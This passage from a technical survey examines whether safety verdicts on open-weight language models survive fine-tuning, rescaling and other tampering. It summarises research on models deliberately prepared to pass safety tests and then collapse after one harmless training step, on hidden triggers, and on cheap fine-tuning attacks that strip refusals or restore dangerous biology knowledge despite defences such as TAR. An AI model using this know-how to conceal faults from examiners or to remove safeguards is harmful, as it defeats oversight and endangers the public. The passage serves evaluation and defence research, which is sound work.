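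### Do real language models behave like this?

The attention layers of a language model contain pairs of matrices that affect the output only through their product, so doubling one matrix and halving its partner leaves every output unchanged. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proved that no standard training method keeps the original and rescaled models equivalent when both use the same learning rate. This includes AdamW, a very common method that adjusts the step size for each weight. The distortion in the relative size of a matrix's step grows with the square of the scaling factor under plain gradient descent, but only in proportion to the factor under methods like AdamW.

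Kim also measured the effect in a language model with 123.8 million weights. Rescaling pairs of its matrices changed its error on held-out text by less than 0.0001. He then trained the original and the rescaled copy for 5,000 more steps, after which the rescaled copy had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 24.62, against 20.84 for the original. This confirms the mechanism in a real architecture, but the damage was to general quality, and Kim did not steer the model towards any particular answer.

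The evidence on hidden misbehaviour comes from two models that Bakman and colleagues made fragile: the version of Llama-3.2-3B described earlier and a version of Mistral-7B. The table gives the Llama results for one training step on the 32 harmless examples from the Alpaca instructions. The score on each of the three safety tests is the share of answers that an automatic judge rated safe.

| Test | Original model, before and after | Prepared model, before and after |
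|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.975 → 0.973 | 0.954 → 0.085 |
| HarmfulQA (harmful questions) | 0.966 → 0.965 | 0.947 → 0.427 |
| Aegis2.0 (mixed requests) | 0.970 → 0.970 | 0.929 → 0.543 |
| TriviaQA (correct answers) | 0.588 → 0.582 | 0.549 → 0.062 |
| Supposedly forgotten private facts (0 is best) | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 1.000 |

An examiner who saw only the "before" figures would have had little reason to prefer the original model. The fault also persisted, as the prepared model still scored only 0.185 on AdvBench after 200 steps on the same harmless data.

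The effect depended a good deal on the training data and the length of the step. One step on Dolly, another set of general instructions, cut the AdvBench score to 0.223, while a step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely lowered it. But a customer who trains only on mathematics could still trigger the failure with a longer step. When the step was ten times as long, training on GSM8K raised average harmfulness on AdvBench from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. At a tenth of the original step length, the researchers could not produce the effect, because their models either failed the tests beforehand or did not change much afterwards.

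They also tested the prediction about capacity by counting how many random sequences a Llama model could conceal before a step and reproduce after it. The number rose roughly in line with the rank of the LoRA adapter, from 2 to 16. Bakman and colleagues conclude that larger models can hide more, which is plausible, but the experiment varied the size of the adapter on one model, not the size of the model.

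These experiments do not quite match the theorem, because the prepared models were not exact functional copies of the originals and some question could in principle have revealed a difference. The researchers concede this, and reply that someone who knows a fixed set of test questions in advance can make a fragile model that passes them. That is a good reason to distrust public benchmarks when the supplier may be dishonest, but it is weaker than the theorem, under which even a secret and unlimited test would fail to tell the models apart. Making a fragile language model whose outputs exactly match the original's remains an open problem.

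None of these experiments measured a system's goals. The theorem applies to goals only to the extent that someone can express a bad goal as a list of forbidden answers.

### Could it happen by accident?

Bakman and colleagues built their fragile models on purpose. Their theorem shows only that some of the weights that compute a given function are fragile, not that training is likely to reach them. In the two-unit example, someone had to choose a factor of 10 and a shared unit to get the result.

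The limited evidence suggests that ordinary models are much less extreme. The original Llama hardly changed after one step. The original Mistral was less steady, and its AdvBench score fell noticeably after a single GSM8K step, from 0.852 to 0.786, but did not collapse. Over longer runs, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that misalignment rates stayed about the same while models trained on about 728 million tokens (words or word fragments) of harmless conversation. Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear only after a model had learned its new task.

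The imbalance in the two-weight example also arises naturally, but it is usually mild. Kim found that in Pythia, an open model with 410 million weights, paired matrices in the deeper layers had come to differ in size by a factor of up to about 6. In his own 101-million-weight model, though, correcting the natural imbalance barely changed the final quality.

For a developer who trained a model in the ordinary way and has no reason to deceive anyone, a hair trigger is a remote possibility, and the gradual erosion that fine-tuning can cause is a more pressing concern. But an outside examiner judging a stranger's model through an API cannot rule out a hair trigger by querying the model. She has to rely on an assumption about how the weights were produced, and usually only the supplier can vouch for it.

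### Tests that use the weights

The theorem does not apply to an examiner who can inspect the weights (a white-box test). In the two-weight example, she could tell the models apart by their weights, and she would see from the gradients of −0.1 and −10 that a small step will have a large effect.

Raw gradients can be misleading in a real network, however. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proved that rescaling pairs of matrices can put a network's parts in any order of apparent importance without changing its outputs. In one case, he used raw gradients to choose 22 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) to delete from a small classifier. Two versions of the classifier with identical predictions gave lists that differed in four heads. After pruning, one version scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%. An examiner who used raw gradients to locate a model's refusals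 could presumably make the same kind of mistake.

Kim's remedies are to balance each pair of matrices before measuring, or to use a score that no reparameterization can alter. They work for studying what the model computes now, but not for predicting how it will respond to the next training step, because a score that ignores reparameterization gives $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ the same value even though those two models respond very differently. The raw gradient is better for that prediction, although it shows only that something will change a lot, not whether the change is for the worse.

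Balancing works better as a treatment than as a measurement. Balancing the weights themselves turns $(10, 0.1)$ back into $(1, 1)$, and Kim proved that two rescaled copies of a model train identically after both the copies and the training method's running averages are balanced. A company that hosts fine-tuning could do this before every run. (Rescaling can also serve as a defence, by making weights harder to retrain.) But scaling whole matrices does not undo every reparameterization. In the two-unit example, it leaves the shared unit in place, and the training step on A still moves the answer to B, though only to 1.007. It is also unknown whether balancing would help with the prepared Llama model, whose fault did not come from an inserted matrix.

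The most direct test is to fine-tune the model into some descendants and examine them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared this kind of trial fine-tuning with attacks that change only the model's input. Fine-tuning usually got past the safeguards more often, so it gives a more cautious estimate of what could go wrong. The study covered only nine models and found no clear evidence that success at one kind of attack predicted success at the other.

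Fine-tuning on harmful examples would not reveal a hair trigger, though, because it breaks the safeguards of practically every open-weight model. Both Llama models would presumably fail. To separate them, the examiner has to use harmless data, and the result then depends on which data and settings she chooses. If she had tried only GSM8K with the short step, she would have passed the prepared model. Hossain and colleagues reduce this risk by searching over training settings for each pair of model and attack. Casper and colleagues consider trying every kind of tampering computationally prohibitive, although a single run of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

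After a successful trial run, the examiner has still judged the new model only by its outputs, so the theorem applies to that model too. Passing after one training step therefore proves nothing about the second. She also has to decide in advance which datasets, step lengths and numbers of steps her verdict should cover.

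## Ways to define the set of models a verdict must cover

Those choices are one case of a more general one. An examiner who wants a verdict to reach beyond the tested checkpoint $\theta$ has to name a class of permitted modifications $\mathcal{M}$, a cost function $c$ and a budget $B$. Together they fix the reachable set:

$$S_B(\theta) = \{\, m(\theta) : m \in \mathcal{M},\ c(m) \le B \,\}$$

A modification $m$ is a complete recipe for turning one set of weights into another. For a fine-tuning run, the recipe includes the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of the examples, because changing any of these gives different weights. The cost function assigns each recipe a number, such as its price in dollars, and the budget is the highest number the verdict covers.

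The one-step condition of Bakman and colleagues fits this form. Their recipes are single gradient steps of any length on one dataset, and the budget is one step. The reachable set is a half-line starting at the checkpoint. Every model in it is at most one step away, but its weights can be arbitrarily far from the checkpoint's, so a reachable set can be called small only relative to a stated cost function.

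A set defined by a budget of 500 training steps includes the model at every step up to 500. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) trained eleven open-weight models for 500 steps to recover hazardous biological knowledge and tested them every 100 steps. The damage didn't grow steadily, and in some models it temporarily shrank. A model that passes at the end of the budget may therefore have failed at an earlier step, where anyone could have stopped training.

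People also modify descendants, for example by fine-tuning a model and then rounding its weights. If $\mathcal{M}$ allows only one modification, it excludes the resulting model. If it allows chains of modifications, the work has to be added up from the original checkpoint. Even then, a limit on the work each person can do is misleading, because anyone can start from a descendant that someone else has published without repeating the earlier work. If that descendant is already unsafe, they only need to download it.

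### Four test cases

An examiner could measure cost by the distance between weights, the training effort, the amount of data, the method or the change in behaviour. It helps to try each measure on the same four models, all made from a checkpoint that refuses harmful requests:

- a noisy copy, with a small random number added to every weight;
- a worst-case step, which moves the weights a short way in the direction that does the most damage to the refusals;
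- a long harmless fine-tune, for which a customer trained the model for thousands of steps on school mathematics, and which still refuses;
- a reparameterized copy, with different weights and exactly the same outputs.

A verdict meant to hold for ordinary customers should cover the long fine-tune, and one meant to hold against adversaries has to cover the worst-case step as well. Both should cover the reparameterized copy, since anyone can make one without training. The noisy copy matters least, because hardly anybody makes one on purpose. The table gives the value of each measure for each model.

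| Measure | Noisy copy | Worst-case step | Long harmless fine-tune | Reparameterized copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Large | Small | Usually modest | Anything above zero |
| Training effort | None | Small | Large | None |
| Data | None | A few examples | Many examples | None |
| Method | Outside most lists | Inside if the list has fine-tuning | Inside if the list has fine-tuning | Outside most lists |
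| Behaviour | Small | Large | Depends on the test prompts | Zero |

### Distance between weights

The simplest neighborhood is a weight ball, which contains every set of weights $\theta'$ with $\|\theta' - \theta\| \le r$. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. Weight balls are attractive for proofs because a verdict on the whole ball applies to every model inside it, even one produced by a method nobody has invented yet.

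A model's distance from the verified checkpoint is a poor predictor of whether it is still safe. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise with a typical size of 0.01 per weight to Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the model's score on a refusal test unchanged at that size. The model has about 7 billion weights, so the noisy copy is about 840 away from the original ($0.01 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9}$). AdamW usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step, so ten steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 cover a distance of at most about 8, roughly a hundredth of the distance to the noisy copy. Yet when they fine-tuned the same model for ten steps on harmful examples, its refusals collapsed while its other abilities stayed intact.

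Noise spreads its movement over billions of directions. If one particular direction weakens refusals, noise of size 0.01 per weight moves the model by only about 0.01 along it, however large the total distance moved. A fine-tuning run on harmful examples can put much of its movement along that direction.

A ball that leaves out the worst-case step therefore has to be very small, and then it leaves out useful models too. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, proved that inside a ball the loss on the safety data can rise by at most the radius times the model's local sensitivity, the steepest rate at which that loss changes with distance. They then fine-tuned a Llama-2 model in two ways, either holding it near its starting weights or mixing in data from its earlier training. Holding it near kept the earlier training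 well but left the model worse at the new task. (Their "safety" data were ordinary instructions, so the experiment concerns the retention of training in general.)

The set may also need different radii in different directions. *AsFT* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B stayed safe under far larger changes along the direction in which safety training had moved it than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

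The reparameterized copy can be far from the original, like the two-weight models $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, so a ball will leave out some models with identical outputs. An examiner could instead measure the shortest distance between any reparameterized copy of one model and any such copy of the other, which is zero for a model and its own copy. This distance is right if the verdict is only about present behaviour, but wrong if the verdict also has to hold after more training.

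### Training effort

Defining the set by the effort needed to reach a model is closer to measuring what an attack requires. Casper and colleagues note that some evaluators count tokens while others count steps, computation or human effort, which makes their results hard to compare.

A budget counted in training steps is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because it leaves out the memory and time that each step takes. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed a defence that stops ordinary fine-tuning from working, then showed that an attacker can restore normal training by making the model larger. Against the strongest version of the defence that they attacked in a small language model, this raised the memory needed from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

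The set can be defined as all models reachable within a budget of either computation, meaning the number of arithmetic operations, or money. A money budget is easier to compare with what an attacker can afford, but the price of computation falls. If it halves every two years, 1,000 dollars will buy 32 times as much computation in ten years, so the reachable set of a published model would grow while the verdict on it stayed the same. The set reachable within a computation budget also grows, though more slowly, because researchers find methods that achieve more with the same number of operations.

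The long harmless fine-tune takes more effort than a short attack by any of these counts. It takes thousands of steps, whereas Qi and colleagues needed five to undo much of Llama's safety training. Any effort budget large enough for an ordinary customer is therefore large enough for that attack. A verdict that every model within such a budget is safe would be false, and a budget small enough to make it true would exclude most customers.

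Reparameterized copies need no training, so they fall within any effort budget as long as $\mathcal{M}$ includes them. Including them can change which other models a budget covers. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model on a task and then removed the ability, which lowered its accuracy from 91.7% to about 53%, where guessing would give 50%. In one run, further training restored the ability in 280 steps, but it took only 25 steps from a rescaled copy with exactly the same outputs. A budget of 100 steps would therefore include the restored model only if the attacker may rescale the weights first. Rosati and colleagues recommend stating whether the permitted attacks include this kind of preparation, and counting the computation it uses separately if the claim is about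 computation.

### Data

The number of training examples is another natural budget, especially for a company that hosts fine-tuning and sees what its customers upload. The number alone is not much use, because in experiments by Qi and colleagues, ten harmful examples did more damage than thousands of ordinary ones.

A poisoning budget works better. It assumes that the trainer means to use a particular dataset $D$ and asks what an adversary could achieve by tampering with part of it. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, give the formal version. In the notation used here, their reachable set is

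$$\{\, \text{Train}(\theta, \tilde{D}) : \tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}_n(D) \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{T}_n(D)$ contains every dataset that an adversary can make from $D$ by adding or removing up to $n$ examples. A milder version lets the adversary alter up to $n$ examples, each by a limited amount. The training procedure stays fixed, including the starting weights, the settings and the order of the data. Computing the exact set is infeasible, so Sosnin and colleagues compute a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and these limits enclose the whole set along with some models that nobody could reach. They applied this to tasks such as medical imaging and predicting energy use, on networks far smaller than a modern language model.

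This is the only one of the five measures under which the long harmless fine-tune uses none of the budget. If $D$ is the customer's mathematics dataset, the customer's model is the centre of the set, and only departures from that model use up the budget. The drawback is that the set applies to only one training run, so the company would have to compute a new one for the next customer, who has a different dataset.

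A poisoning budget is also meaningful only if someone trustworthy runs the training. Nobody can ensure that for published weights, because an adversary who has them can choose the whole dataset and all the settings. A cap on the number of tampered examples therefore doesn't restrict which models the adversary can produce.

### Method

An examiner can instead list the permitted methods, such as adapters of rank 16 or less and rounding to two named formats. If each entry on the list produces exactly one model, the set is finite and she can test every model in it, so no proof is necessary. For example, four rounding formats give four models to test.

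Adapters are harder to cover because a rank limits the form of the change $BA$ but not its size. Even the rank-one adapters form an infinite set that stretches arbitrarily far from the checkpoint. Casper and colleagues include low-rank changes among those known to damage safeguards, so a limit on rank doesn't exclude the worst-case step. It does exclude the two cases that need no training, adding random noise and multiplying the whole matrix by 8, because both change the matrix in every direction at once and a low-rank adapter can't. A verdict limited to adapters therefore doesn't cover the models a customer can make by rescaling the weights before attaching an adapter.

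Lists of methods also go out of date and are incomplete. Besides fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues name pruning, merging, rounding, distillation (training another model on this one's outputs), planting hidden triggers, and altering the model's internal activity while it runs. They note that researchers have not yet tested these other methods adversarially against models built to resist tampering.

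Some routes to harm don't change the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a model that its developers had kept from learning about biological threats. It still answered questions about them well when the prompt included a textbook or paper with the answers. No definition of a reachable set of weights covers this case, so a verdict on dangerous knowledge has to deal with it separately.

### Change in behaviour

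If behaviour is what matters, it seems sensible to measure behaviour. Take a reference set $X$ of prompts, and for each one compare the probabilities that the two models give to every possible answer:

$$D(\theta, \theta') = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\theta'}(y \mid x)}$$

This average divergence is zero when the models give the same probabilities on every prompt in $X$, and it grows as the modified model makes the original's likely answers unlikely. The neighborhood is every model with a divergence below some limit. The reparameterized copy has a divergence of exactly zero. The noisy copy's is a little above zero even when its test results have not changed, since Chen, Wei and colleagues found that their noisy models often structured their sentences differently but still reached the same answers.

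The measured size of a change depends on the choice of $X$. A fine-tune that makes the model much better at mathematics will look like a large change if $X$ contains mathematics and a small one if it doesn't. The model that Qi and colleagues built with a secret phrase would look nearly unchanged on any reference set without the phrase. Averaging can also hide a serious fault. If two models agree on all but 10 of 10,000 prompts and have a divergence of 5 on those 10, the average is only 0.005.

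If the examiner puts a good selection of harmful requests into $X$, any model within a strict divergence limit refuses almost as often as the original, practically by definition. The claim that every model in the set is safe is then true but nearly useless, because nobody knows which recipes lead to models in the set without making the models and testing them. A developer can use the divergence to check a descendant that already exists, but not to predict what people will be able to make.

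Zero divergence between models doesn't guarantee that they will still behave alike after another update, either. Bakman and colleagues prove that a neighborhood of models that all behave alike can contain some that the next customer's update will break immediately.

Each measure fails on at least one of the four cases, so a practical definition has to combine them. A hosting company might fix the method, cap the number of steps and screen the data, then use the divergence to decide which finished models to examine more closely.

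### The cheapest unsafe descendant

The recovery cost $R(\theta)$ measures the budget needed for recovery, so it doesn't require choosing one in advance, but it depends on the same $\mathcal{M}$ and $c$. Leaving a method out of $\mathcal{M}$ can raise $R(\theta)$ but never lower it, so a high value may only mean that $\mathcal{M}$ is missing methods.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues express it as a waiting time. They fix an attack $A$, with its data, training method and settings, and count the steps $t$ until the expected loss on the attacker's examples falls to a threshold $\epsilon$:

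$$\tau(\theta; A) = \min \{\, t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon \,\}$$

The recovery cost in steps is the smallest value of $\tau$ over all permitted attacks. Under this definition, a certificate is a provable lower bound on the recovery cost.

A definition of "unsafe" should also limit how much ability a model may have lost, because a ruined model is of no use to someone who wants to do harm. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed this limit from a tenth to a fifth, they found more harmful models. When they removed it, some models scored as harmful but had lost so much ability that they might not have helped anyone do harm. Two measurements of the effort needed to recover harmful behavior are not comparable unless the limit on lost ability is stated.

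Researchers have a working test for "unsafe" when it refers to refusals or dangerous knowledge, but not when it refers to goals, so nobody can yet compute how much effort it would take to turn a model with acceptable goals into one with unacceptable goals. Any such figure is an inference from experiments on refusals or on answers to questions.

A recovery cost also means little by itself. An attacker who wants a harmful model can start from the released checkpoint, from another public model or from nothing, and he will presumably take the cheapest route. Let $A_0$ be the cost of the cheapest route that avoids the new checkpoint. Then the release saves him

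$$\max(0,\ A_0 - R(\theta))$$

Whether the scrubbed model helps an attacker depends on which model it is compared with. Over three runs, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues needed 252 steps on average to restore the lost ability. A model that had never learned the task reached the same level in 75 steps, and a randomly initialized one had not reached it after 1,000. The scrubbed model therefore gives an attacker a big head start over random initialization, but releasing it would save no steps if the model that had never learned the task were already public. The rescaled copy changes the result again, because it needed only 25 steps, fewer than any of the others. These results come from a tiny model on a simple task, the rescaling figure comes from a single run, and the model that had never learned the task was also worse at the abilities the scrubbing was meant to preserve.

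The comparison sets an upper limit on useful budgets. A developer gains little by proving that no one can misuse a model for less than 10 million dollars if a competitor's equally capable model costs 100 dollars to misuse. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or distill one, presumably for a similar reason. But $A_0$ depends on other people's releases, so any developer can cite the least protected public model as an excuse. The alternative must also be about as capable, since a weak model can't replace a strong one in the tasks that worry people most.

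The upper bound that trials give on $R(\theta)$ can be very loose. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method called TAR and reported that it was the first to withstand the paper's own attacks. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues later retrained a TAR-protected model to recover its knowledge of dangerous biology, aiming for a score of 60%. At the lowest learning rate, the score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, it passed 60% in about 66 steps. Somebody who had tried only the low rate would have reported that recovery takes more than 500 steps. Reports of how many steps recovery takes should therefore include the number and variety of attempts.

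### Ordinary users and adversaries

A verdict must also specify whether it covers all the models in the reachable set or most of them. The choice depends on who modifies the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, which has no adversary and aims to prevent accidents, from a security regime, in which motivated attackers of varying skill and budget try to bypass the safeguards. They consider their own defence useful in the safety regime but prove that it cannot guarantee security, because knowledgeable attackers can undo it if they accept a larger model.

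In the safety regime an average is appropriate. Let $P$ be the distribution of modifications that ordinary users make. The verdict then claims that

$$\Pr_{m \sim P}[\, m(\theta) \text{ is unsafe} \,] \le p$$

for some small $p$. Random noise is a tempting stand-in for $P$ because it is easy to generate, but ordinary users don't move in random directions. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared directions at equal distances. Moving Qwen2.5-7B towards the developer's own further-trained version did about as little harm as noise. Moving it towards a version fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions damaged it sooner. A figure for random noise is therefore too optimistic for customers whose data differ from the original training data.

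In the security regime, the verdict must hold for every recipe in $\mathcal{M}$ within the budget. How well the adversary searches also matters. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, 40 independent attempts have a 33% chance of finding one that works, and 300 attempts have a 95% chance. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials per model-attack pair and report both the worst result over all attacks and an average over the malicious ones. They use the average to indicate how much searching an attacker would need. It is useful for judging whether amateurs would be deterred, but it is not good evidence of safety against experts.

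The regime and the class of modifications $\mathcal{M}$ are separate choices. A company that hosts fine-tuning has adversaries among its customers, so it needs a verdict that covers the worst case, but it can shrink $\mathcal{M}$ by fixing the training method and refusing some data. A developer who publishes the weights faces the same adversaries but cannot restrict how they modify the model, so $\mathcal{M}$ contains every modification they can think of.

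### A statement of scope for an imaginary model

Suppose a company releases a language model called Tern-8B. It offers fine-tuning on its own machines and also publishes the weights. A usable statement might read as follows, with invented figures:

1. This verdict concerns the refusal of requests in eleven listed categories by Tern-8B, version 1.2, whose file has the published fingerprint. It makes no claim about the model's goals.
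2. It covers descendants that customers make through the company's fine-tuning service, with adapters of rank 16 or less, at most 50,000 examples and three passes over them, at the company's fixed settings. It also covers those models after rounding to either of two named formats.
3. For ordinary customers, the claim is that fewer than 1 in 200 such descendants will answer more than 2% of the test requests. The company made 600 descendants from a random sample of last year's customer datasets, and none exceeded the limit.
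4. For hostile customers, the company claims nothing in advance. It examines every descendant before the customer can use it, and its examination can miss hidden triggers.
5. For people who download the weights, the company has no lower bound on recovery cost. In 200 trials that included fine-tuning, merging, pruning and rescaled copies, the cheapest unsafe descendant cost 40 dollars at October 2026 prices and lost less than a tenth of its general ability. The same trials on the most comparable public model found one for 35 dollars.
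6. The verdict doesn't cover distillation, documents or tools that a user supplies, or further changes to descendants that other people have published.
7. The company will repeat the trials after twelve months, or sooner if somebody publishes a cheaper attack.

The figure in item 3 follows from a standard rule. If 600 random trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 600, or 1 in 200. This bound holds only if next year's customers resemble last year's. Item 5 is the weakest part of the statement and, for anyone worried about misuse, the most important. On these trials the release saves an attacker nothing, but both prices are upper bounds, and a better attack might work on Tern-8B alone. To replace the 40-dollar figure with a guarantee, the company would need a proof covering every recipe in the class, including those it never tried.

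## How safety varies in the weights around a checkpoint

Whether such a proof is possible depends on how many of the nearby models are unsafe and where they lie. Researchers have mostly studied this by moving all the weights in small steps along a chosen direction and testing the model at each step. Nearly all of these tests measure refusals or general ability, so any conclusions about a model's goals are inferences.

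### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues introduced the main idea in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They took two random directions, $\hat{d}_1$ and $\hat{d}_2$, scaled to a standard length, and scored the model at points around the checkpoint:

$$f(\alpha, \beta) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat{d}_1 + \beta \hat{d}_2)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the distances moved, and $S$ measures harmfulness, for example as the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The model stayed about as safe as the checkpoint when the weights moved a short distance, but its safety collapsed beyond a certain point. Plotted against $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $S$ has a flat floor with steep walls, and Peng and colleagues called this safe region a safety basin.

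How flat safety looks around a checkpoint depends on how it is scored. Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and found a basin when they counted right and wrong answers, but a smooth slope when they measured the probabilities behind the answers. Suppose a model begins its refusal with probability 0.95, and noise cuts this to 0.55. If the program always picks the most likely word, it still prints the refusal, so the score stays the same although most of the margin has gone.

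### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues compared different kinds of direction in weight space for the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They measured safety with AdvBench, general ability with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), mathematics with GSM8K and coding with HumanEval (short programming tasks).

Adding random noise to the weights revealed a safety basin around all three models, but its width varied. On Llama and Qwen, safety survived about as much noise as general ability did, whereas on Mistral it failed much sooner. Coding was more fragile on Qwen, where the score fell from 0.88 with no noise to 0.86 with noise of 0.002 per weight, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The basin's flat floor was wider in larger Qwen models. It was almost absent at half a billion weights, and nearly twice as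 wide at 32 billion as at 7 billion. With enough noise, the models lost every ability, so random noise that breaks a model's refusals mostly breaks its other abilities too.

The width of Qwen's safety basin is less certain than the 99% confidence attached to it suggests. That confidence was for noise of 0.01 per weight, but the raw scores show perfect safety only up to 0.001, and another part of the same study puts the basin at 0.003. The smaller figures are easier to believe because coding had already failed completely at 0.006. Noise of 0.001 corresponds to a distance of about 84 from the checkpoint, 0.003 to about 250, and 0.01 to about 840. Even 84 is ten times as far as ten ordinary training steps can move the model.

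To find the worst direction, Chen and colleagues searched for the weight change that raised the loss most, among changes of the same length as the noise. On every model and test, the score had already reached its worst value at the smallest distance they plotted, so the experiment shows that the score collapses close to the checkpoint, but not at what distance. This direction also destroys all of the model's abilities, which makes it less useful to an attacker than a direction that removes only the refusals.

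Fine-tuning can move a model in one of these more dangerous directions, as the ten steps on harmful examples did to Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues found that the directions taken by more ordinary fine-tuning lay between the cliff and the random basin, depending on the data.

They also looked at emergent misalignment by calculating two gradients for Qwen2.5-7B, one from the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used and one from the secure code. The model stayed safe over a much shorter distance along the insecure direction, while its general ability lasted about equally long along both. This result is suggestive, but AdvBench measures refusals, which can stay almost unchanged while a model becomes malicious in other ways.

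Chen and colleagues propose random noise as an upper limit on the damage from well-meant fine-tuning, since training aims to improve a model and noise does not. Their results contradict this when noise and fine-tuning move the weights equally far. They trained a language model with 127 million weights on web text, and after training its loss on that text was 3.05. Adding noise of 0.035 per weight raised the loss to 7.41. Fine-tuning the model on a different collection of web text instead raised it to 8.53 and moved the weights only a hundredth as far.

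A weaker version of their claim survives, that models which tolerate noise tend to forget less. Of six ways of training the model, adding noise to the weights during training gave the smallest losses both under noise (3.52) and after this fine-tuning (6.69). But the match is loose. One variant tolerated noise better than the standard model and then forgot more, with a loss of 10.42 after fine-tuning. (They also use the width of the basin to prove a bound on damage, by a technique called randomized smoothing.)

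### A few sensitive directions

A short training run can thus harm safety more than a random change to the weights hundreds of times as large. Springer and colleagues at Princeton offer a geometric explanation.

Write $i$ for one of the skills into which they divide alignment, such as refusing harmful requests. The alignment loss $\Delta u_i$ is the fall, after a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. They assume that the starting model is already optimal, meaning that it gives exactly the ideal probabilities. The loss is then zero at the checkpoint and cannot be negative anywhere else, so the checkpoint is the bottom of a bowl. For small changes,

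$$\Delta u_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F_i\, \Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F_i$ measures how strongly each small change in the weights alters the model's answers. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of weights, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the answers change along that direction. Springer and colleagues hold that a few eigenvalues are large and the rest almost zero, so safety is sensitive to changes in only a few directions.

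If so, a random step is almost harmless. For a step of length $\eta$ in a random direction among $n$ weights, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u_i] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\, \mathrm{Tr}(F_i)$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(F_i)$, is the sum of the eigenvalues. Suppose a model has a million weights and ten sensitive directions, each with an eigenvalue of 100. A random step of length 1 then costs 0.0005 on average, while a step of the same length along a sensitive direction costs 50. This accounts for both the basin and the cliff.

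Springer and colleagues reject the flat-geometry argument that fine-tuning for an unrelated task should be safe because its updates would barely move the weights in the few directions to which safety is most sensitive. They reject it because fine-tuning updates are not random, and because the directions of both the update and the sensitivity change during training.

### How curvature steers training, and the fourth-power law

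A toy model with two weights shows how an update that starts out harmless can become harmful. Let $a$ be a weight that helps with a customer's task and $s$ a weight to which safety is very sensitive. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is $L = -a + as$. The gradient at the start is $(-1, 0)$, so training raises $a$ and leaves $s$ alone, and a check of the first step would find nothing wrong. But once $a$ is above zero, lowering $s$ also lowers the loss, so training begins to lower $s$. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $-t^2/2$.

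If the safety loss is $50s^2$, it is about 0.00125 at $t = 0.1$, 0.02 at $t = 0.2$ and 0.33 at $t = 0.4$. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by about 16, because the weight's drift grows roughly in proportion to the square of the time, and the loss grows in proportion to the square of the drift.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version for gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small. With $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the checkpoint $\theta^*$, and $\nabla g$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the weights move as

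$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\, \nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

The first term is the initial direction of training, and the second is the bend in its path. $O(t^3)$ stands for everything that shrinks at least as fast as $t^3$. Let $P_i$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a change lying in the sensitive directions. The theorem then needs the following conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

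- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the sensitive directions all have eigenvalues of at least $\lambda$, and the other eigenvalues add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the first movement almost misses the sensitive directions, so that $\|P_i\, g\| \le \varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling:** the bend points into them, so that $\|F_i^{1/2} P_i \nabla g\, g\| \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma$ above zero.

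Putting the steps of the proof together gives a lower bound on the damage:

$$\Delta u_i(t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - c\,\varepsilon\, t - O(t^3)\right)^2 - O(t^3)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and the bound applies while the bracket is positive. Its main term is $\gamma^2 t^4 / 8$, the fourth-power law. (The summary of the result has an extra factor of $\lambda$, but $\gamma$ already includes the steepness.)

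The law depends on idealizations. Real training takes finite steps on small batches, usually with a method that rescales the steps. No real model is optimal, though Springer and colleagues show that a weaker assumption about the shape of the bowl near the checkpoint is enough. The degradation they describe as inevitable is inevitable only where the coupling $\gamma$ is above zero. They did not measure $\gamma$ in any model because calculating $\nabla g$ for a large network takes too much compute.

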